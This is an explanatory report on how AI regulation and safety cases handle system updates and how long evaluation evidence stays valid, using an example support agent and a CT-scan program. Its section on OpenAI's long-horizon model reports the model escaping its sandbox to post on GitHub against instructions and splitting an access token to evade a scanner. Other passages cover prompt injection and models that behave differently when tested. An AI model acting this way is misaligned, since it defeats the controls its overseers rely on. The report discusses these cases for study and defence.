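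Draft guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products, offers a more concrete test for software updates. An update counts as substantial if it gives attackers a new way in, makes a new kind of attack possible, or alters how probable or how harmful a known risk is. By this test, the support agent's address tool would matter a great deal, but correcting a typo in the system prompt would not. Schnurr values the method but warns against copying its thresholds, since the AI Act also covers issues such as bias.

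Even if the test is clear, the people who need to apply it may not know that a system has changed. The AI Act does not appear to oblige a customer who modifies a system to inform the original provider. A provider that offers a general-purpose system through an API may have thousands of customers and know little about what they have built with it.

Suppose the vendor tests an update by sending one applicant in ten to the new version of the tool and comparing it with the old one. Schnurr notes that this could count as either research on the new version or deployment of a modified system. If it counts as deployment, the new assessment may have to come before the experiment that would show whether the update is an improvement. The Act allows high-risk systems to be tested in real conditions, but it requires a testing plan, registration and the informed consent of the people involved.

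### Changes settled in advance

Article 43(4) makes an exception for high-risk systems that continue to learn after sale. Changes to these systems are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance, assessed them and described them in the technical documentation. The definition of substantial modification in Article 3(23) works similarly for other systems, because it covers only changes that the provider did not foresee or plan.

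The vendor of the hiring tool could therefore plan for monthly retraining on the same kind of applications and set limits on how far accuracy may fall for any group. A version that exceeded those limits would no longer qualify for the exception. A vague entry such as "We may improve the model from time to time" should not be enough, since it describes no specific change to assess. Schnurr describes the breadth of the initial assessment as a strategic choice for providers, because a broader one costs more at the start but avoids some reassessments later.

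For medical devices, the exception has to fit with a second set of EU rules. In its note *Conformity assessment of continuously learning AI-based medical devices in the EU*, the law firm Hogan Lovells considers it unclear how the two sets of conformity requirements apply to a device that keeps learning.

An approved plan for one system also does not cover the systems that depend on it. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses one AI system to estimate each patient's surgical risk. A second system uses that risk score to suggest doses of anaesthetic, and a third uses it when watching for deterioration on the ward. To reduce false alarms, the third system tolerates larger changes in the vital signs of low-risk patients.

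The first vendor then recalibrates its system on data from more recent patients. The update makes the score more accurate for elderly people and stays within the vendor's plan. But the other vendors tested their systems with the old scores. If the new version gives a patient a lower score, the ward system may now wait longer to call a nurse. The hospital's combined system has changed in a way that could harm patients, although no single system has undergone a substantial modification.

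### Security and monitoring after sale

A new attack technique cannot be a substantial modification either, because it changes nothing in the system. The Act deals with such threats through continuing duties. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to maintain an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. They must resist attempts to exploit their weaknesses, including through poisoned training data and inputs designed to make the model err. Prompt injection fits this description, though Article 15 does not name it.

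Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance after sale to check that it still complies. Where relevant, the analysis must include how the system interacts with other AI systems, so the hospital's vendors should look for effects like the late ward alarm. A provider that finds its system no longer meets the requirements must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it.

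Suppose an applicant can hide instructions in a CV that move it to the top of a hiring tool's list. The tool might fail Article 15 from the day somebody discovers the technique, but its conformity assessment remains formally in place. Fixing the flaw depends on the vendor noticing it, and Article 72 does not set an interval for attack tests or require a threat feed. The EU has also dropped its plan for a compulsory monitoring template, and the Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary one by 2 September 2027. A vendor could use ETSI's continuous auditing to organise its monitoring.

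### Later dates and older systems

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union postponed them in July 2026, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems with listed purposes, such as the hiring tool, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

Systems that reach the market before those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly. One lawfully sold copy is enough to exempt later copies of the same type and model. A vendor that first sells its hiring tool in November 2027 can therefore continue selling it for years without any conformity assessment under the Act, as long as the design stays the same. (Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.)

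This spares vendors from redesigning products that are already in use, but it also gives them a reason not to improve those products. A vendor might postpone a better defence against malicious CVs if the work could count as a significant design change and make the whole Act apply to its tool. The Commission could reduce this problem by clarifying that ordinary security fixes do not count.

### Triggers in the Code of Practice

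The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as the language model behind the support agent. Developers can show that they comply by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document from July 2025. Its safety and security chapter covers the most capable models, those with "systemic risk".

According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026), the Code ties evaluations to changes in a model's training compute, inference compute (the computing power it uses to answer) or "affordances", such as access to tools. The developer also submits a Model Report, which sets out the risks and why the developer considers them acceptable. It must update the report if it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that this justification has been materially undermined, for example because the model has gained new tools.

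Under the Code, events outside the model can also require an updated report, including serious incidents and developments that undermine earlier evaluations. A newly published way of getting past a model's safeguards could therefore require one even if the developer had changed nothing, whereas Article 3(23) would not require a new assessment in that case. When the developer changes the model, it must update the report before releasing the change. It must also send the EU's AI Office an updated report on its most capable models on the market at least every six months, with exceptions such as when a model's capabilities have not changed.

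These reports would be of limited use to the retailer. They go to the AI Office rather than to customers, and they concern large-scale dangers such as biological weapons, not fraudulent refunds. The developer also decides what is "material". Kwon and Casper point out that regulators depend on the developer's own reports, because nobody monitors the changes independently.

### Predetermined change control plans for medical devices

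The maker of a medical device normally needs a new submission to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. In December 2022, Congress created an exception for future changes described in a predetermined change control plan, which the FDA can authorise together with the device. The maker can then carry out those changes without another submission.

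The FDA's guidance for AI devices divides the plan into three parts. The description of modifications lists the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make. The modification protocol sets out the data, retraining methods, tests, pass marks and steps for releasing an update. The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of each change, how the changes might affect one another, and their combined effect.

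A hypothetical program flags suspected bleeding in CT scans of the brain. The authorised version finds 92% of bleeds. The company expects hospitals to buy new scanners, so it includes a plan for retraining.

| Part of the plan | Entry |
|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Retrain on scans from new types of CT scanner, with no change of purpose or patients |
| Modification protocol | Test on scans the developers have never seen. Find at least 92% of bleeds overall and 90% for each scanner type, with false alarms on no more than 10% of healthy scans |
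| Impact assessment | The program should improve on new scanners but could get worse on old ones, so each type has its own pass mark |

A year later, the retrained program finds 94% of bleeds overall but only 86% on the oldest scanners. The average has improved, but the update fails the protocol, so the company may not release it. The company adds more scans from the oldest scanners to the training data. The next version finds 93% of bleeds overall and 91% on the oldest scanners, with false alarms on 8% of healthy scans, so the company releases it and informs the hospitals. If the company later wants the program to detect skull fractures as well, it needs a new submission, because the plan does not cover that purpose.

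If the test included only 100 bleeds from the oldest scanners, finding 91 of them gives a 95% confidence interval of about 84% to 95%, so the true detection rate could easily be below the 90% limit. The FDA can raise this while reviewing the plan and ask for more scans. This review is the main advantage over the Code of Practice, under which the developer judges whether its own change was material. The device maker still runs the tests, but it cannot choose a more lenient pass mark after seeing the results.

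Such a plan works for changes that a company can describe in advance, which excludes attack techniques that nobody has invented yet. US law addresses those separately by requiring makers of devices that contain software and can connect to the internet to submit a plan for monitoring and fixing security vulnerabilities after sale. They must issue regular updates for known vulnerabilities that pose an unacceptable risk, and patches for critical ones as soon as possible. They must also supply a software bill of materials.

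The FDA generally does not require a new submission for a change that only strengthens a device's security and has no other effect on it. A newly discovered vulnerability therefore leads to a repair but does not automatically trigger a new review. Makers have less reason to delay a patch under this rule than under the EU's exemption for unchanged designs.

### Many small changes

Each of these rules can miss a series of individually harmless changes. Kwon and Casper give the example of a system that a company assesses in January. Throughout February, the company fine-tunes it (trains it further on additional data) daily, connects it to tools and changes how staff use it. By March its capabilities may be substantially different, but if the company classified every change as immaterial, none will have triggered a disclosure.

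Their example concerns AI that developers use internally and the disclosures that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require. They argue that the rules could fail in this way, but they don't document a case. They believe the problem is worse for internal AI because no customers are asking for stable versions, but it can also affect a certified product that changes often.

Suppose 1% of malicious test tickets succeed against the support agent in January, and each daily update raises the rate by 0.1 percentage points. The company reassesses the agent only if a single update raises the rate by more than 0.5 points. After 40 updates the rate is 5%, but no update has triggered a reassessment. If the company had compared each version with January's instead of the previous day's, the sixth update would have triggered one.

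Comparing with January also requires fewer test tickets. At the same statistical standard as the earlier calculation of 770 tickets, distinguishing a 1% attack success rate from 1.1% takes roughly 160,000 malicious tickets on each version, while distinguishing 1% from 5% takes about 280. A company that tests only the latest change would therefore probably find no significant difference, and could truthfully report this every day while the agent became much easier to attack.

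A cumulative threshold limits the total change since the last full assessment. Schnurr proposes a similar approach for the EU, with a periodic review of whether several small updates together amount to a substantial modification. Everyday updates could then go ahead without a new assessment each time. Schnurr adds that the Commission should weigh the benefit against the extra work for providers.

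The threshold needs a fixed reference version. If the maker of the brain-scan program were allowed to lose one percentage point of sensitivity with each update, five updates could take it from 92% to 87%. The pass marks in its plan prevent this because they stay the same when the program changes. The FDA also asks for an assessment of all the planned changes together, which serves the same purpose but cannot cover the combined effect of changes outside the plan.

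Deciding what to add up is harder. Opposite changes can cancel out in an overall score, so the retailer would need a separate limit for each requirement. Counting updates would be simpler and easy for an auditor to check, but would treat trivial and dangerous updates alike. Kwon and Casper describe a similar trade-off for the scope of AI laws. Mechanical thresholds are easy to verify but may not track risk, whereas criteria based on what a system does are better matched to risk but depend on companies' reports. For an agent, a limit on the cumulative change in test results would probably work best alongside a short list of changes that always require a reassessment.

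### Duties set by the calendar

Fixed dates avoid disputes over whether a change was large enough to require a new assessment. SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, both require large developers of frontier models to send regulators a confidential quarterly summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The developers must also review their published safety frameworks every year. Between these dates, each developer uses its own criteria to decide whether it has modified a model enough to require a disclosure. Kwon and Casper object that regulators receive only summaries and cannot independently check them.

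Illinois's SB 315 requires annual audits from 2028. An annual audit can catch the combined effect of 40 small updates even if the company considered each one trivial, provided that the auditor tests the current system or compares it with the previous year's version. But if a change is made at a random time, the next audit is six months away on average, compared with about six weeks under a quarterly schedule.

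California's SB 813 would let private certifiers decide what triggers a new assessment. Under the bill's 2025 text, the state's attorney general would designate private organisations to certify AI models and applications, and a certificate would help a developer defend itself in certain lawsuits over harm. Each organisation would have to submit a plan specifying how long its certificates last and the technical thresholds at which an update requires renewed certification. It would also have to withdraw certification from models and applications that no longer meet its requirements.

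The 2025 text does not set one interval or one definition of a significant update for every product. A certifier could therefore require a new assessment of a support agent whenever it gains a tool, and use different thresholds for a program that reads brain scans. But developers could choose among certifiers, and one that required fewer reassessments would be cheaper and more convenient. The attorney general would have to compare the thresholds in the certifiers' plans and reject any that are too lenient, which requires technical expertise that a law enforcement office may not have.

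## Giving evaluation evidence a period of validity

Legal rules can require a provider to reassess a system, but they rarely specify which old test results the provider may still use. After a change in March, the retailer could repeat all of January's tests or none of them. Several proposals from 2026 take a middle course by giving each result its own validity period, whose end can depend on a date, an event or both.

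### The missing premise

January's test is evidence only that one configuration of the support agent, handling certain kinds of ticket, withstood certain attacks. To apply the result in March, the retailer must assume that the new model, the address tool, the Portuguese tickets and the latest injection technique make no difference. Test reports seldom state such assumptions. They are sometimes true, for example when the only change is a corrected typing error, but this one is false for the March agent.

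Whether a test must be repeated after a change depends largely on who has the burden of proof. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) describes DO-330, an aviation standard for software tools, which requires a new qualification if a change affects how the tool's outputs relate to the certification objectives. The burden of proof is on the applicant, who must show that the change has no such effect. Under a similar rule, the retailer would have to repeat the attack test after February's model update unless it had evidence that the old result still held.

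Readers of published evaluations often cannot check the premise. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (Iacono, 2026) examined 40 studies that appeared between July 2025 and July 2026. Only seven identified the exact version of a model, and 35 included a model family that already had a successor. The median age of the newest model in each study was 281 days. Iacono chose the studies for variety and coded them alone, so the figures do not describe the field as a whole.

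*Certifying Ghosts* (2026), a critique of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, proposes that a certificate should no longer attest that a product was secure on a particular day. It would instead attest that an AI agent keeps testing the product with current attack methods and reports what needs fixing. This claim is easier to keep true, partly because it tells a buyer less; it can be true even of a product that fails the tests.

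### The case for dated tests

A dated test result remains evidence about the system that the researchers tested, as Iacono argues, even after that system changes. The change can narrow the range of conclusions the result supports, but it does not make the result false. Other people can repeat the test on the same version, if it is still available, to check the result. Repeating it is much harder when the system changes every week.

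Long examinations can also find problems that frequent checks miss. An agent that issues two $90 refunds for the same order passes all three of the retailer's refund checks, however often they run, but an examiner who spent a week reading refunds order by order would probably notice. Similarly, if the retailer sends the same ten malicious tickets every day, it has 3,650 results after a year but has tried only ten attacks. An outside examiner can also test a fixed version with its own instruments, whereas continuous evidence usually comes from the operator's software.

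These are good reasons to keep long examinations, but they do not justify relying on the results indefinitely. Auditors can also combine the two approaches. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four levels of assurance for the most advanced AI systems, with confidence rising as auditors get deeper access and more time. The lowest level is an audit lasting a few weeks, conducted mainly through an API. The second lasts months and adds staff interviews, internal documents and some continuous monitoring. The third runs for years, and the fourth is continuous verification designed to detect deliberate deception by the company.

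### Failures that OpenAI's tests missed

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that the company's existing evaluations had not captured. They appeared during limited, monitored internal use of a model built to work alone for long periods. Earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying.

In one case, OpenAI had told the model to post its results only to Slack, but the instructions for its public benchmark task called for a submission on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it, and then made the public submission. In another case, a scanner blocked the model's attempt to retrieve other systems' private solutions because it detected an access token. The model split the token into two disguised fragments and joined them only while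 its program was running, so the scanner never processed the whole token.

OpenAI paused access and turned the incidents into new tests. It trained the model to remember instructions better over long runs and added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session. It then replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low severity. It then restored limited access and, as of 20 July 2026, had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since.

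The account comes from the company itself and gives no counts, and a replay of known incidents cannot show how the safeguards would handle a new kind. The account is still strong evidence that real use can reveal what earlier tests missed. Running the old tests every day would probably not have helped, because the failures came from persistence that tests designed for shorter tasks may not bring out. But in the GitHub incident, an internal evaluation with a long enough task did expose the behaviour, which supports the defenders of thorough testing.

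### Expiry by date and by event

The simplest way to limit a result is to give it an expiry date. Gilda and Gilda (2026), in *Position*, suggest that ratings by crowd workers might stay valid for weeks, a controlled study with human evaluators for months, and a mathematical proof indefinitely. An expired result would count as "uncertain, not disproved". They acknowledge that a team could keep its results valid by rerunning tests without improving them, and reply that renewing weak evidence only yields more weak evidence. That is true, but the retailer could still rerun January's forty injection wordings every month and report the score as up to date. Gilda and Gilda have not tested how quickly results lose their value.

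*The AI Evaluability Gap* (2026) uses exponential decay as a rough model of how evidence ages, but notes that real evidence often loses its value in jumps. If confidence in the retailer's January test halved every 90 days, 79% of it would remain after 30 days. But if somebody published the new injection technique on day 30, the result would from then on be almost no use for judging the system against that technique, though it would still be a fair guide to the old wordings.

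For this reason, other proposals set an expiry date but also let certain events end validity sooner. The working draft *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a document for each AI agent at a bank, stating that the agent works reliably at a given level of autonomy, in a given setting, for given kinds of action and under given controls. The claim is valid until its period ends or something material changes, whichever comes first. A model update, a new tool, wider credentials or a weakened control can narrow the document's scope or void it.

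### Building, breaking and verifying a claim in R-BED

*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), short for Risk-Based Evaluability Design, is the most detailed of these proposals and among the newest. The paper, dated 5 November and written by an independent researcher, sets out rules for deciding whether a configured system may operate and for how long. The procedure has four stages, called build, break, eval and improve, which the paper illustrates with an invented customer-support agent much like the retailer's.

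In the build stage, the company states a claim that a test could refute, such as that a check on its server rejects refunds above the limit, whatever the model writes. Before testing, it also sets a maximum of 10% for the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the rate of excessive refunds that get through. This is a lenient threshold for a small pilot, and Srivastava notes that a general release would need a far lower one.

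In the break stage, testers try to make the claim fail. Hidden instructions in retrieved notes lead the agent to request an excessive refund in 3 of 20 attempts. The testers then force 25 such requests directly, and none is paid. In the eval stage, the company compares the evidence with the threshold. With no failures in 25 attempts, the upper limit on the failure rate is 13.7%, so the claim is "unresolved", which does not count as safe.

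The company adds an independent authorisation service to the agent. Under R-BED, every such repair is a new claim that needs its own evidence, so the procedure starts again. A reviewer from outside the team that built the agent forces 60 excessive requests, and again none is paid. The upper limit falls to 6.0%, and the claim is now "supported", but only for this version, this payment system and this period. The company is still not allowed to deploy the agent fully, because it has no evidence from realistic use that unauthorised refunds never happen, but it may run a pilot on 5% of tickets for 30 days.

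Srivastava writes that 29 clean tests are enough for a 10% threshold. That is correct for a one-sided limit, but the example uses two-sided intervals, which require 36. A company with 30 clean tests could therefore pass or fail depending on the formula, so it should choose the formula in advance, along with the threshold.

### Four activities with different schedules

Srivastava writes that evidence has "a validity period, not a refresh rate". A company reviews a result when its validity period ends or when something the result depends on changes, so it does not need to rerun every test continuously. It divides the rest of the work among activities used to answer different questions.

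| Activity | When it happens | What it establishes | Example for the support agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar review | When a result or an authorisation expires | Whether the evidence is still current | Checking the dates of January's results in April |
| Continuous monitoring | Continuously to monthly, depending on the risk | Whether a measurement has crossed a threshold | Counting refunds without a matching approval |
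| Scheduled challenge | Monthly to yearly, depending on the risk | Whether safeguards and monitors still work | Forcing an excessive refund request |
| Event-triggered reassessment | After a change, an incident or drift | Whether particular evidence still holds | Repeating the attack test after a model update |

For the most serious risks, the suggested schedule is a daily check of the measurements, a weekly review by a person, a monthly test of the safeguards and a new authorisation at least every 90 days. These intervals are only illustrations.

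The separation partly addresses the objection to shallow checks. If a log shows no excessive refunds, the payment limit may be working, or nobody may have attacked it. Only a deliberate attempt to exceed the limit can show which is true. Scheduled challenges also test the monitors. For example, testers can plant a failure and check whether an alarm goes off.

### When a change invalidates evidence

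R-BED keeps a register of evidence. Each entry records the configuration, the test conditions, the date, the owner, and the components the result depends on, including how much each component matters. When a component changes, the register looks up the effect in a table.

| Importance of the component | Patch | Minor change | Major change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Review | Retest | Invalid |
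| Relevant | No effect | Review | Retest |
| Peripheral | No effect | No effect | Review |

"Review" means a person confirms the result still holds. A result marked "retest" can support the existing authorisation until a deadline, but the company may not use it to give the agent more authority. An "invalid" result supports nothing, and any claim that rests on it becomes unresolved. The register then shows that someone must reconsider the authorisation. Unlike the software behind ETSI's living certificate, the register does not revoke anything itself.

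The table's main advantage is that it keeps retesting in proportion to the change. A major model update would invalidate the attack test but not unrelated results, so the company would not have to repeat every test after each change. However, the table works only if the company classifies its changes honestly. It also treats each change separately, so it does not account for the combined effect of many patches. Srivastava acknowledges this gap and recommends a cumulative limit.

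No trial of R-BED exists. Srivastava supplies a script that reproduces the example's calculations, but all the counts are invented, so the script shows only that the rules give definite answers. The paper lists seven hypotheses for others to test, including hypotheses about whether reviewers would agree on the status of the same evidence, whether independent testers find failures that a company's own team misses, and whether companies can keep such records at an acceptable cost. Cost may determine whether anyone uses the method, since a real agent could need hundreds of entries.

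### Safety cases that change with the system

A register shows which results are current, but a safety case is needed to explain why they justify running the system. Like the security assurance cases in the CertifAI project, a safety case links claims to evidence, but its main claim is that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and engineers are meant to maintain them from the start of development until the system goes out of service. Keeping a safety case up to date is harder for AI because changes are frequent and sometimes invisible to the operator.

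Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, published in January, offer a reusable pattern for systems that keep changing. The main claim is that the system "remains acceptably safe" after a particular update. Three arguments support it:

- The company followed its procedure for controlling changes and can undo the update.
- The new version does not do significantly worse than the old one on safety tests.
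- Safety measurements from daily use stay within limits that the company set in advance.

Records of who approved the update, and on what evidence, complete the case.

The first argument has the same gap as ETSI's rule on new models, because a supplier's unannounced update does not trigger the owner's procedure. Lee and colleagues themselves cite updates outside the owner's control as a reason traditional safety cases do not suit AI.

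A small test can satisfy the second argument too easily. Suppose one of 100 malicious tickets succeeds against the old version and four of 100 succeed against the new one. The difference is not statistically significant, so the update would pass, even though attacks may now succeed four times as often. Another pattern in the same paper uses a better criterion, non-inferiority, which requires the company to show that the new version is not worse by more than a set margin. With a margin of two percentage points, this update would fail, because the results are compatible with an increase of about seven points. The paper's case study, on a tool for scoring bids for government contracts, uses the non-inferiority pattern rather than the one for changing systems.

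Part of the revision could be automatic. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) describes a way to feed safety measurements from a running system into its safety argument, so that confidence in each claim rises or falls with the measurements. The paper adds that regulators and auditors may prefer periodic summaries to live data, and that some measurements are updated only rarely.

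### Five results and a new refund tool

Suppose the retailer gives the support agent a second refund tool, which compensates customers with gift cards. The cards come from a different system, so the payment system's $100 limit does not apply to them. The retailer has five earlier evaluation results.

| Evidence | What it depends on | Effect of the new tool |
|---|---|---|
| The payment system limits refunds to $100 | Payment settings, and no other way to pay refunds | No longer supports the $100 rule |
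| None of 300 malicious tickets led the agent to attempt an excessive refund | Model, prompt, filter, all tools, known attacks | Lapses |
| The payment log shows no refund above $100 without approval | A log that includes every refund | Lapses until the log includes gift cards |
| The address tool returns only the address of the customer who wrote the ticket | That tool's code and permissions | Still stands |
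| Staff found the answers to 200 Portuguese tickets satisfactory | Model, prompt, documents, mix of questions; to a small extent, the tools | Needs a review |

The first result is the most misleading. The payment system still enforces its limit, so the hourly check will keep accurately reporting "$100 or less". But the policy covers all refunds, and the agent can now issue a $500 gift card without breaching that limit, so the check no longer proves that the agent follows the policy. A safety case would make this gap visible if it included the step "All refunds go through the payment system".

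Rerunning the same 300 tickets would not be enough for the second result, because none of them tries to obtain a gift card. The retailer has to add attacks on the new tool. It does not have to repeat the address test, because the restriction is in the lookup tool's code and does not rely on the model's judgement. If the restriction were only in the system prompt, the result would depend on how the model behaves with its new set of tools, and the retailer would have to repeat the test.

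### Dependencies nobody declared

The gift cards trigger no warning if the register lists only the payment settings as a dependency of the first result. In January there was only one way to pay a refund, so the team might not have thought to record that fact. Under R-BED's rules, an incomplete list of dependencies can give less protection than an empty one. Any change larger than a patch requires a retest if an entry lists no dependencies, but if it lists some and omits the important one, the register treats the result as unaffected.

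Declaring broad categories is a partial remedy. An entry that depends on "the complete list of tools" also covers tools created after the entry was written. The retailer could also find some unsuspected dependencies by changing one component at a time in a copy of the agent and checking which test results change.

Even a complete list of changes is useless if nobody notices when one occurs. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that an outside tool server can widen what an agent can do by changing its tools' descriptions, without the operator deploying any new code. The paper recommends a new approval or a narrower scope whenever a tool is added, its format changes or the agent passes work to another agent.

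Shared components create dependencies across many systems. Hsu and colleagues cite the bank BNY, which reports that 20,000 employees are building agents on its internal platform. An overly broad permission in a shared template could affect every agent built from it without appearing in any agent's individual record. Hsu and colleagues propose that the platform have a separate document and that, if its claim fails, the documents of all the agents that rely on it become void.

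Expiry dates limit the damage from dependencies that remain unknown. If the payment-limit result expires after 90 days, someone has to review it even if no trigger has gone off, and may then ask whether the agent has another way to pay. But renewal cannot correct a test that was misleading from the start. Rao and colleagues (2026) note that some models have recognised that they were being tested and may behave differently in ordinary use.
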